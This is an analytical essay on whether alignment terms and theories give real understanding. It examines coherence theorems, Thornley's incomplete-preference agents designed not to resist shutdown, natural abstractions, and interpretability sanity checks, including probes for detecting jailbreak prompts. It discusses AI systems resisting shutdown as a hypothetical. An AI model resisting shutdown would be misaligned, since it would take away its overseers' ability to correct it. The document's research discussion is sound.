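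The figure of 21% shows that most of the experts had little contact with the people who use the term, but it doesn't measure how many of them understand the idea. Someone who has never heard the term may have worked out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, and someone who has heard it often may be no better at explaining it than most people are at explaining how a zipper works.

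This doesn't show that alignment's terms are empty. Few biologists could define a "regular cardinal", and that is no reason for set theorists to worry. Specialists coin terms for ideas that they refer to often and that take a paragraph to explain. The term "instrumental convergence" lets a theorist ask a colleague in one line whether the idea applies to a system trained to accept being shut down. Names also help people learn. Giffin and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults learned categories faster when the categories had names.

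Unlike set theorists, who make no claims about the organisms biologists study, alignment theorists make claims about the sort of system that machine-learning experts build. These experts are therefore among the people best placed to object. A term that four out of five of them have not heard has faced fewer objections than its popularity within the alignment community would suggest. Repeated citation within the community can also make a phrase seem settled, as critics say has happened with "coherence theorems".

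Shared vocabulary has not produced agreement on at least the largest question in alignment. Christiano and Yudkowsky introduced many of the field's concepts and know them thoroughly, yet their estimates on that question differ by about 50 percentage points. This is mild evidence against the worry that people who learn the terms simply absorb a conclusion along with them. It is also a reason to doubt that the terms have made the question much clearer, since two people who both understood it clearly might be expected to give closer estimates.

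Alignment researchers do not always know what their colleagues think. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about how the rest of the field would answer. On some questions the guesses were far off. This matters because in Sloman and Rabb's experiments, participants' sense of understanding depended on what they believed about the scientists. If each member of a group wrongly believes that the others find a definition clear, they could all feel that they understand it a little better, even though nobody understands it.

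### Telling a useful term from an idle one

A term's popularity and how satisfying it makes an explanation are therefore poor guides to whether the term is any good. A better start is to replace the term with its definition and check what the explanation claims. "Randy took the painting because he has Depathapy" becomes "Randy took the painting because he tends to do what people tell him". This modest claim rules out theft for money, and the name added nothing to it. "The system resisted shutdown because of instrumental convergence" becomes "the system resisted shutdown because it was pursuing something, and being switched off would have got in the way". This goes beyond what anyone observed and could be false. The system may have been copying a story in which a robot refuses to be switched off. If so, its behaviour should not change much when shutdown no longer interferes with its task.

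Some good terms have no agreed definition yet, because finding one is the point of the research. Researchers can still test whether they apply such a term consistently. Suppose two researchers separately read descriptions of 40 AI systems and label each system "goal-directed" or not. Each applies the label to 20 systems, and they agree on 36 of the 40, when guessing would have given about 20. They clearly use the word in much the same way, but this alone doesn't show much, since they may both be responding to something superficial, such as whether a system writes about itself as "I".

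Ann and Raj next check a behaviour they didn't use in the sorting, such as whether each system carries on with a task after the user cancels it. If 15 of the 20 systems that Ann called goal-directed do this, and only 4 of the other 20, the term helps them predict behaviour they had not yet examined. It does not matter much that they cannot define the term, since chemists usefully sorted acids from other substances long before they had a good theory of acids. If the numbers are 8 and 8, Ann and Raj use the word in the same way, but it doesn't help them predict whether a system will carry on with a cancelled task.

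A term that fails one such comparison might pass another, and its users will be tempted to keep looking until it does. They can guard against this by saying beforehand which behaviour the label should predict. The test requires existing systems to sort, so it works for "goal-directed" but not for terms that apply only to machines nobody has built. For those terms, theorists have to rely on substitution and on arguing with people who do not already share the vocabulary.

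## Cases from alignment theory

A few alignment theorists have argued in public with people who checked their proofs, and some have described how it felt to find a mistake. Their accounts are more direct evidence about deconfusion than experiments with zippers and anagrams. But people mostly write about ideas that failed when someone checked them, not ideas that passed or were never checked, so these accounts can help explain how theorists go wrong but can't show how often they do.

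### The argument from coherence theorems

Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous assume that it will maximise expected utility. An agent does this if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a holiday has a utility of 10, a coat 4 and nothing 0. A 50% chance of the holiday then has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed coat.

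For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety often supported this assumption by citing "coherence theorems". Elliott Thornley, who was on a philosophy fellowship with the Center for AI Safety, set out their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other available strategy in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

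- There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
- Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
- So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

Writers who accept this typically add that such systems will tend to acquire power and resist being shut down. Thornley examined the cited theorems and concluded that none supports the first premise.

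### What the theorems prove

The best known of these theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
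- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture is worse.

The theorem implies that an agent that breaks an axiom is not an expected-utility maximiser, but it doesn't imply that the agent will lose money, be exploited or otherwise be worse off.

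The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, shows that a plan for acting on what one observes is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

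Thornley found similar gaps in the other theorems:

| Result | Concerns dominated strategies? | Shows that preferences must be complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | No | No, completeness is an axiom |
| Savage | No | No, it also starts from axioms |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | No | No, it also starts from axioms |
| Cox | No | No, it covers only degrees of belief |
| Dutch book arguments | Yes | No, they cover only degrees of belief |
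| Complete class theorem | Yes | No, it assumes completeness |

Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Someone could obey those rules and still have no settled preference between two jobs.

### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley pointed out that an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Overlooking this possibility may make completeness seem too obvious to need a theorem, since an agent that has to choose will choose one of the two, and we can call it indifferent if it doesn't care which.

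Suppose you have no preference between two pots of ten dollars. You are indifferent between them, because adding even a dollar to one would make you prefer it. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If somebody adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, so nobody can describe it as maximising expected utility.

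The usual argument against preferential gaps is that they allow a trader to exploit the agent. Suppose the agent owns the egg, and the trader offers it two swaps in turn:

1. The trader offers the album for the egg. The agent does not prefer the egg, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the egg less a dollar for the album. The agent does not prefer the album, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the egg less a dollar, although it could have kept the egg and the dollar. An indifferent agent, which values the album exactly as much as the egg, would avoid this loss because it would prefer the album to the egg less a dollar and refuse the second swap.

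However, the agent with the gap may accept these swaps but does not have to. Thornley suggested that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. Refusing would not go against any of its preferences, since it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar. It also would not regret the result, since it does not think the egg is better than the album.

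He also showed that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason ahead. Suppose the agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and C. The policy forbids B only if B is worse than A, and that would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, so an agent that could see this coming would have taken A.

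### How the claim spread

Thornley thinks the claim came from a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked the completeness and continuity axioms.

Later writers were often more confident and less specific. In an appendix, Thornley quotes one who told readers that anyone who departs from the theory must be following a dominated strategy, and sent them elsewhere for an explanation. A reference page listed four results as coherence theorems, including Cox's theorem and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and carried a notice that nobody had assessed its quality. Other writers were more careful, including one who added in brackets that the situations in which an agent would lose out might never arise.

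An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the coherence theorems to many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. That would be impressive evidence if the theorems were all about the same thing, as Perrin's different measurements of molecules were. But Cox's theorem is about belief, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences, and neither involves losses. Listing them together makes the claim look better supported than any one of them would.

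Yudkowsky had a different explanation of why people were not persuaded. In a conversation that Thornley quotes, he said that to grasp utility as he does, people would need to do homework exercises that he did not know how to prescribe. One might be to take an agent whose choices supposedly could not fit expected utility and work out how to pump money from it, or find money that it would pass up, and to do this a few dozen times. People plausibly learn a concept by using it, as students learn physics by solving problems, but an understanding that only homework can convey is hard for anyone else to check. The agent with the egg and the album is this kind of exercise, and the trader cannot pump money from it if it follows Thornley's policy.

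The appendix shows that a community repeated a precise mathematical claim for years, though readers could have checked it by looking up the theorems. Borrowed understanding could explain this, since many who repeated the claim had reason to think somebody else had checked it, but so could haste or loose writing. Nobody quoted in the appendix reports feeling that they understood the theorems. Thornley collected only examples of the error, so the appendix doesn't show how many people described the theorems correctly.

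### Replies to Thornley

One commenter offered a trading argument to supplement the complete class theorem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with but has lost three pence. The commenter meant this to establish transitivity. For completeness, the commenter proposed that the trader could use any gap in the agent's preferences to move it in whichever direction helped the trader, since an agent with no preference should not object.

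Thornley replied that the three-penny cycle rules out only circular preferences, which is less than the theorem needs, and that his policy defeats the second trick. The commenter asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that steers the future, is not dominated, and does not look like an expected-utility maximiser, adding that a rock isn't dominated either, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley described an abstract agent with the same gaps as in the egg example, but not an actual system. When somebody suggested that such agents might be worth studying, the reply was that an agent can be dominated by forgoing free money as well as by paying it out. A further comment pointed out that the obvious examples do not seem to support this, since an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana would still swap the apple for a banana and $10,000.

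Thornley partly conceded the trading argument for transitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two pence poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley answered that an agent who knew about the later trades would take A immediately. But he added that he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting how advanced AI will behave. Without that assumption, the trading argument may work. He thought completeness was still undefended.

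Other critics objected to his title. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said one could use the same reasoning to write an essay called "there are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Someone could question one of those conditions, but Arrow's theorem would still exist. Thornley answered that he used "coherence theorem" as earlier writers had, to mean a theorem that links dominated strategies to expected utility without further assumptions, and that no such theorem exists.

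Another critic complained that no English summary of a theorem can list every assumption, and proved a small coherence theorem to show that such theorems exist. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any world to any other. If no cycle of moves makes the agent lose money overall, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it again ruled out only cycles. The critic had already pointed out that the function contains the disputed assumption, because it gives a single number for every pair of worlds and so leaves no room for gaps in the agent's preferences. The notation makes complete preferences look like part of the setting, which shows how a mathematician can assume something without listing it as an assumption.

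By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics. The critic accepted that there are no coherence theorems under Thornley's definition, but found the definition strange and thought others had already made the important objection. The two still disagreed about whether the community had made a serious error or had only summarised too loosely.

In 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and his colleague David Lorell published a toy coherence theorem. They assumed that each action has a fixed result and that only the final state of the world matters, and proved that some ways of acting cannot be optimal unless every final state is equally good. For example, suppose an agent can reach any state but always stays where it is. Whichever state it starts in, it rejects all the others, so each state would have to be at least as good as all the others. This counters the view that any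 behaviour can count as maximising something interesting. It does not settle the question about completeness, because it treats the agent's choice of a state as evidence that the state is at least as good as the alternatives. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states might also stay where it is.

### What is still in dispute

It is unclear how much an agent with gaps in its preferences would differ from an expected-utility maximiser. One commenter thought that Thornley's agent was very close to being one. Once it has swapped the egg for the album and refused to swap back for less, it behaves like an agent that valued the album at least as much all along. Another commenter suggested that such an agent acts as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem, but pointed out that an agent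 can have a great many gaps and may then behave quite differently from a maximiser.

The answer matters for AI design because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will often have some preference about whether anyone presses the shutdown button. He argues that MIRI's researchers failed in 2015 to find a formula for an agent that allows shutdown because they considered only complete preferences, which they believed coherence arguments required. If he is right, the mistaken claim kept people from searching where a solution might lie. Critics doubt that such an agent would stay as designed once it was highly capable, and nobody has yet built one that capable to test this.

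### Natural abstractions

Wentworth also developed the best-known recent attempt to clarify what a concept is. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains small summaries of complicated things, and that many different minds will find and use the same ones. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because those details make no difference to the mouse a moment later. A robot or a person with quite different goals would also need the cat's position and direction. If advanced AI systems share our concepts, it should be easier to read their thoughts and to tell them what we want.

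*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) separated two claims that people had often conflated. One is that different minds form similar concepts. The other is that these concepts correspond mathematically to redundant information, which many parts of a system carry, so that you could erase any one part and still recover the information from the rest. The temperature of a gas is an example, because measuring any small region tells you roughly what the temperature is everywhere else.

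Wentworth's main result, the telephone theorem, is named after the party game in which people whisper a message along a line. Each person can lose information about the original message but cannot add any, so the amount that survives never increases. Since it cannot fall below zero, it must eventually level off. Wentworth took the information that survives indefinitely as the mathematical counterpart of a natural concept.

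Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof of this theorem, and they agreed that the general idea was plausible. But they found several gaps between the mathematics and the hypothesis:

- **Translation.** A code can preserve every bit of a message and still be practically impossible to decipher. Two minds could therefore hold the same information without either being able to recognise the other's concepts.
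- **Choice of variables.** If two particles are always both to the left or both to the right of some point, the position of one tells you something about the other. A physicist could equally well describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then the redundancy disappears.
- **Infinite distance.** The telephone theorem covers only what survives for ever. The speed of a turning gear matters to somebody standing beside it and is lost in noise in another galaxy, but people still need the concept.

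A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the last gap matters. Suppose a fact survives each step along the chain with 99% probability. It survives 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. The probability approaches zero in the limit, so the theorem would not pick out the fact, even though anyone within ten steps could use it. Most human concepts are probably of this kind.

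### "A bit overexcited"

Wentworth had claimed that, for most physical systems, everything relevant far away can be captured in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He had written that this was "now basically proven", but noted that his proofs had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues objected that the size of the summary was the main point of the claim. They also rejected his statement that the core theory was 80% complete. The theorems did not show that different minds form similar concepts, or that concepts come in separate units.

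In his reply, Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had claimed too much. He had treated exact constraints as if they implied a small summary, an intuition he took from physics, where a few conserved quantities, such as energy, often summarise a great deal. He now thought that this step might not be valid in general. His account is good evidence of how a false sense of completeness can arise. The step felt natural to someone who knew physics, so he did not notice that the proof lacked it.

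Nate Soares, who had hoped to develop a similar theory at MIRI, published his own review in 2023. He explained the appeal of the idea with a box of gas. Knowing the average energy helps you predict the speed of one particle a long time from now, and even a superintelligence can do no better unless it simulates the whole box exactly. Soares had hoped that any capable mind would similarly need concepts like "tree" and "window".

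He found Wentworth's intuitions good but his technical results disappointing. He spent a long time trying to build small examples of one theorem, about information that survives when one repeatedly replaces parts of a system, before learning that it applied only to infinitely many variables and gave no approximate result for finitely many.

Soares also found a confusion in a second argument. Wentworth was using a theorem about when observations have a short summary that preserves everything they reveal about some hidden quantity. He had shown, roughly, that the hidden quantity should be small, but this does not guarantee that the summary is short, as the theorem required. A short summary does exist for heights that follow a normal bell curve. The number of people, the total of their heights and the total of the squared heights preserve everything the measurements reveal about the curve's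 centre and width. The Cauchy curve looks similar but produces far more extreme values. Its centre is still one number, but no short list of totals preserves everything the measurements reveal about it.

When Soares pressed him, Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and said he could tell he had not paid it enough attention because he was "constantly forgetting to distinguish" the two quantities. Shimi had listed sliding between meanings as one sign of confusion, and Wentworth, though technically skilled, did this with mathematical symbols, which are supposed to prevent it.

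In another case, Soares exposed the mistake by reducing an abstract claim to a small example. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up a certain gain. Suppose an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice vetoes it. The alien then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob vetoes that. Both deals together would have left each of them $2 richer. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob could reason well, they would accept both deals and share the gains, or agree beforehand to do so. According to Soares, Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, after Soares had failed several times to make the point in abstract terms.

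### Wentworth's defence and later work

Wentworth thought that some of the criticism applied the wrong standard. He was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to present a finished one, and he believed that formalising too early could commit a researcher to the wrong definitions. He argued that academics spend too much effort on making their work defensible. He also had evidence, which he could not easily show to others, for a rough version of the hypothesis, and he had run some simple experiments on small image-recognition networks. Chan and colleagues agreed that there was little point in formalising the wrong question, but they thought that precise statements would also help him reach the truth faster. One counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim must refute each of its possible readings.

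The work itself gives some evidence for this. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that a proof he had relied on was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. In another post he had said that he would ignore some subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up. Nobody fully formalised the main theorems until Chan and colleagues did so, well over a year after the theorems appeared. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and on three occasions in 2021 he expected tests soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major ones.

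People disagreed about whether Wentworth had misled anyone. Soares thought Wentworth wrote as though his theorems supported his broader claims, when they were at most suggestive, and only to people who already shared his intuitions. Another researcher, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled because Wentworth had always said the mathematics was preliminary. Soares granted that Wentworth had given such warnings but still thought he had oversold his results. People who read only the essays were less likely to encounter the warnings.

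Wentworth later said his confidence had peaked at about the time of his conversations with Soares. He was still digesting new results, his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a "local maximum", and he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems. This fits the idea that a new insight feels most complete before anyone has tried to use it. But this is one person's recollection, and his confidence may have fallen because the criticism persuaded him, not because his initial excitement faded.

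None of this refutes the hypothesis. Evidence from neural networks, most of it gathered by people outside Wentworth's project, is mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar features. But Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which networks with the same design learned the same mathematical task in different ways, even when they saw the data in the same order.

Wentworth and Lorell have continued the work under the name "natural latents". In 2025 they published conditions under which one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's, and the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. This makes progress on the problem of finite systems, but it does not guarantee that the translation is easy to compute, which was part of the complaint about codes.

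In a later review of *Natural Abstractions*, one of its authors stood by the criticisms but doubted that the essay had been very useful, since people were discussing the topic much less. The reviewer's possible explanations were that Wentworth was writing about it less and no longer mentoring junior researchers on a large training programme, that other topics had become more exciting, and that some people had quietly grown more pessimistic. Researchers can lose interest in an idea for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true, so neither the hypothesis's early popularity nor its later decline is good evidence about its truth.

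### An argument that clicked and dissolved

Adam Shimi, whose definition of deconfusion appears above, described a false click in another essay from 2021. A researcher finds that an argument "just clicked" and clarifies a great deal, but then the doubts return. A colleague may find a weak point, or people may disagree about what the terms mean, so that the claim is either trivially right or trivially wrong. The researcher learns that one line of reasoning fails but cannot explain why clearly enough to help anyone else.

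Shimi said he felt like this regularly. He didn't identify a particular argument, so readers cannot check whether the idea was wrong or whether he gave up on it too soon. He also didn't say how often the feeling turned out to be justified. His account does show that the feeling can be strong without lasting, and that his often ended when he had to explain the idea to someone else.

He then described how relief at returning to mathematics can also mislead people. Shimi had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, where he could check a solution and be nearly certain it was correct. After an informal argument failed, he would be tempted to write down a quick definition and study its properties, which felt like real research again. But the theorems would be about the definition, and he might never check whether it matched the idea he had set out to understand.

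Shimi had done this himself with goal-directedness, the property of acting as though one has a goal. He proposed a formal definition based on a system's behaviour, and Wentworth pointed out that it did not capture the idea. Shimi had also written an essay arguing that he didn't need to look at how people would use the concept, but later decided that he had been wrong. Wentworth advised starting from several uses of a concept. Shimi admitted that he and people like him become attached to any "cool formalization" they build, and suggested that researchers should be ready to give up their favourites.

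Eriksson's experiment with the meaningless equation could not test whether mathematical training protects people against mathematics that is relevant but slightly wrong. Shimi's case is direct, though anecdotal, evidence on that question. His training did not protect him from his own relevant but slightly wrong definition. It may have made the mistake more tempting, because he knew what mathematical progress felt like and could get that feeling from the wrong definition.

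Shimi thought that people also apply the wrong standards to such definitions. Mathematicians admire elegant or very general results, but a definition meant to clarify a concept should keep the concept's awkward details. In his experience, most useful definitions in alignment needed only fairly basic mathematics. But he thought that people trained in philosophy or most social sciences were likely to formalise too little, and encouraged them to build more mathematical models, because a precise model is easier to judge than an idea that keeps changing.

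### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In 2020 Soares described MIRI's unpublished research programme as largely a failure. In an online discussion in 2022, a member of MIRI's staff said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past work on alignment had "failed" and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on.

The staff member went on to explain that the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter before somebody built an AI as capable as people at most tasks. This explanation did not treat MIRI's deconfusion as an illusion. Some MIRI researchers were still working on the older programmes or similar ones. The staff member added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed the account, so it may not match their views exactly.

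A project can therefore fail by this standard even if everyone involved understood their results correctly. Suppose a team has ten years to design a bridge and in that time correctly works out how one kind of steel behaves in the cold. If it needs another thirty years to finish the design, the project has failed, even though the team was right about the steel. Similarly, the theorems of logical induction remained true after MIRI's leaders lost hope of solving alignment in time.

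Showing that MIRI's researchers mistook a feeling for understanding would require a particular idea they said they understood, and a proof, experiment or new case showing that they did not. Chan and colleagues and Soares found several such ideas in Wentworth's work, and Wentworth agreed about some of them. MIRI's verdict includes no such idea, and outsiders cannot look for one because much of the research was private. The excitement Soares reported in 2018 did not reliably predict success, since two years later he had lost most of his hope in the programme. But excitement about research is partly a forecast of what it will produce, and a researcher can be wrong about that without being confused about the subject.

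## Explanations of neural networks that looked right and failed a control

Chan and Soares could find gaps in Wentworth's proofs, but they couldn't test his theory on the advanced minds it describes, because nobody has built one. Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, can experiment directly on the networks they are trying to explain. They can read every number in a network, change any of them and see what happens. They can also run a control, a comparison case in which a real effect should be absent. The usual control is a network of the same design whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are random, so it has learned nothing. If a method finds equally convincing explanations in this network, a convincing explanation is not evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

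*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous control that exposed a mistake in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis reported places in its brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches.

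### Two early warnings

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map might highlight the bird's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network with random weights. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what the images showed.

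If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network's weights are randomized and when the network is trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. With most methods, the map for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had trained on real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights.

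Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network, and the two looked alike. People probably found the maps convincing because they already knew the bird was the important part of the photograph, and an outline of the bird fits that knowledge.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a good reply to this criticism, reporting that the results depend on the images. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, the maps highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A photograph of a single bird may be a poor test, since almost any method could reasonably trace the bird.

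The other early warning concerned BERT, a language model. Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by looking for what the sentences that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept when it did not. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the apparent concept was entirely unrelated from one collection of text to the next. Suppose that a neuron's top sentences are all complaints about endings in a collection of film reviews, but descriptions of rivers in an encyclopedia. Someone who looked only at the reviews would have a clear explanation with plenty of supporting examples, but it would not fit the encyclopedia.

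Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the fact that any ordinary collection of text covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Testing the explanation on a second collection of text was enough to expose the mistake, without a random network for comparison, because the explanation did not hold there.

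### How sparse autoencoders work

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller tool that researchers train to recover these directions. It approximates the network's activity at one point as a sum:

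activity ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Researchers train the autoencoder to make this sum close to the real activity while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. If it works as intended, each piece of text activates a few features and each feature means one thing. Early autoencoders had features that responded to DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

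The autoencoder does not name its features, so someone has to look at the passages that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. The word "feature" suggests that there is something in the network to describe. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, then test how well a language model can use each one to predict which passages activate the feature. This test is stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, but nobody has a list of a network's true features to compare the results with.

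### Random networks get similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For another comparison, they gave the trained models random noise in place of words, with fresh noise each time a word appeared.

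They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores with noise were close to chance. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

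A plausible explanation is that a random network preserves much of the regularity in its input. The word "Stark" starts as the same list of numbers every time, so an autoencoder can give it a feature of its own, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. The feature reflects a real pattern in the text, but nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation in small artificial examples and left the cause open.

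They also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random networks responded to one or a few. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe. The average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

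The method had passed a similar control in a 2023 study, where its scores clearly separated trained from random networks, but those networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the earlier result was not a reliable guide to larger models.

### Randomising the tool

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first kept every feature's direction fixed at random values. The second kept the weights that determine which text activates each feature fixed at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", started with random directions that could move only a limited distance during training.

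They ran most of the tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The main results were:

| Test | What it measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variation in the network's activity the features account for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | How well a language model can use the descriptions to predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
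| Sparse probing | How well a single feature identifies something such as the sentiment of a text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders' close matches in these figures come mostly from the soft-frozen kind, which is the least random. Its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. The autoencoders with fully fixed parts did much worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.58 and 0.60. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed which text activates each feature, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The tests can therefore detect a severely restricted autoencoder, but an autoencoder may still score well on them without having found the right directions.

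Sparse probing was the easiest test for the random versions. With its directions fixed at random, an autoencoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any topic by chance. This resembles the mistake in the salmon study.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made up 3,200 features and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. They trained four types of autoencoder and gave each the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

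A sum can be right even when its parts are wrong. If you know that a purse contains 30p and guess the fewest coins that make this amount, you will answer a 20p and a 10p, but the purse may contain three 10p coins. Autoencoders have more information, because they are trained on many totals, and a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, another type recovered 3 out of 3,200 while still accounting for about 67% of the variation.

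### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well autoencoders could detect users asking a chatbot for something harmful, a task people already cared about. The team reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should help with something now. Detecting these users was an application, in Shimi's sense, where failure would be visible.

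For comparison, the team used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the network's activity. They tested both methods on new kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Even on these, the probe scored 0.999, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 999 times in 1,000. Classifiers that used one autoencoder feature did much worse. Those that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

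The team had expected autoencoders to do better on the new prompts because they thought a classifier with only a few meaningful features would pick up the essential concept and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. After seeing the results, they wrote that they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won. The argument had seemed clear enough to build a project on, but they had not worked out what it implied.

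They moved the team's effort away from basic research on autoencoders, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset.

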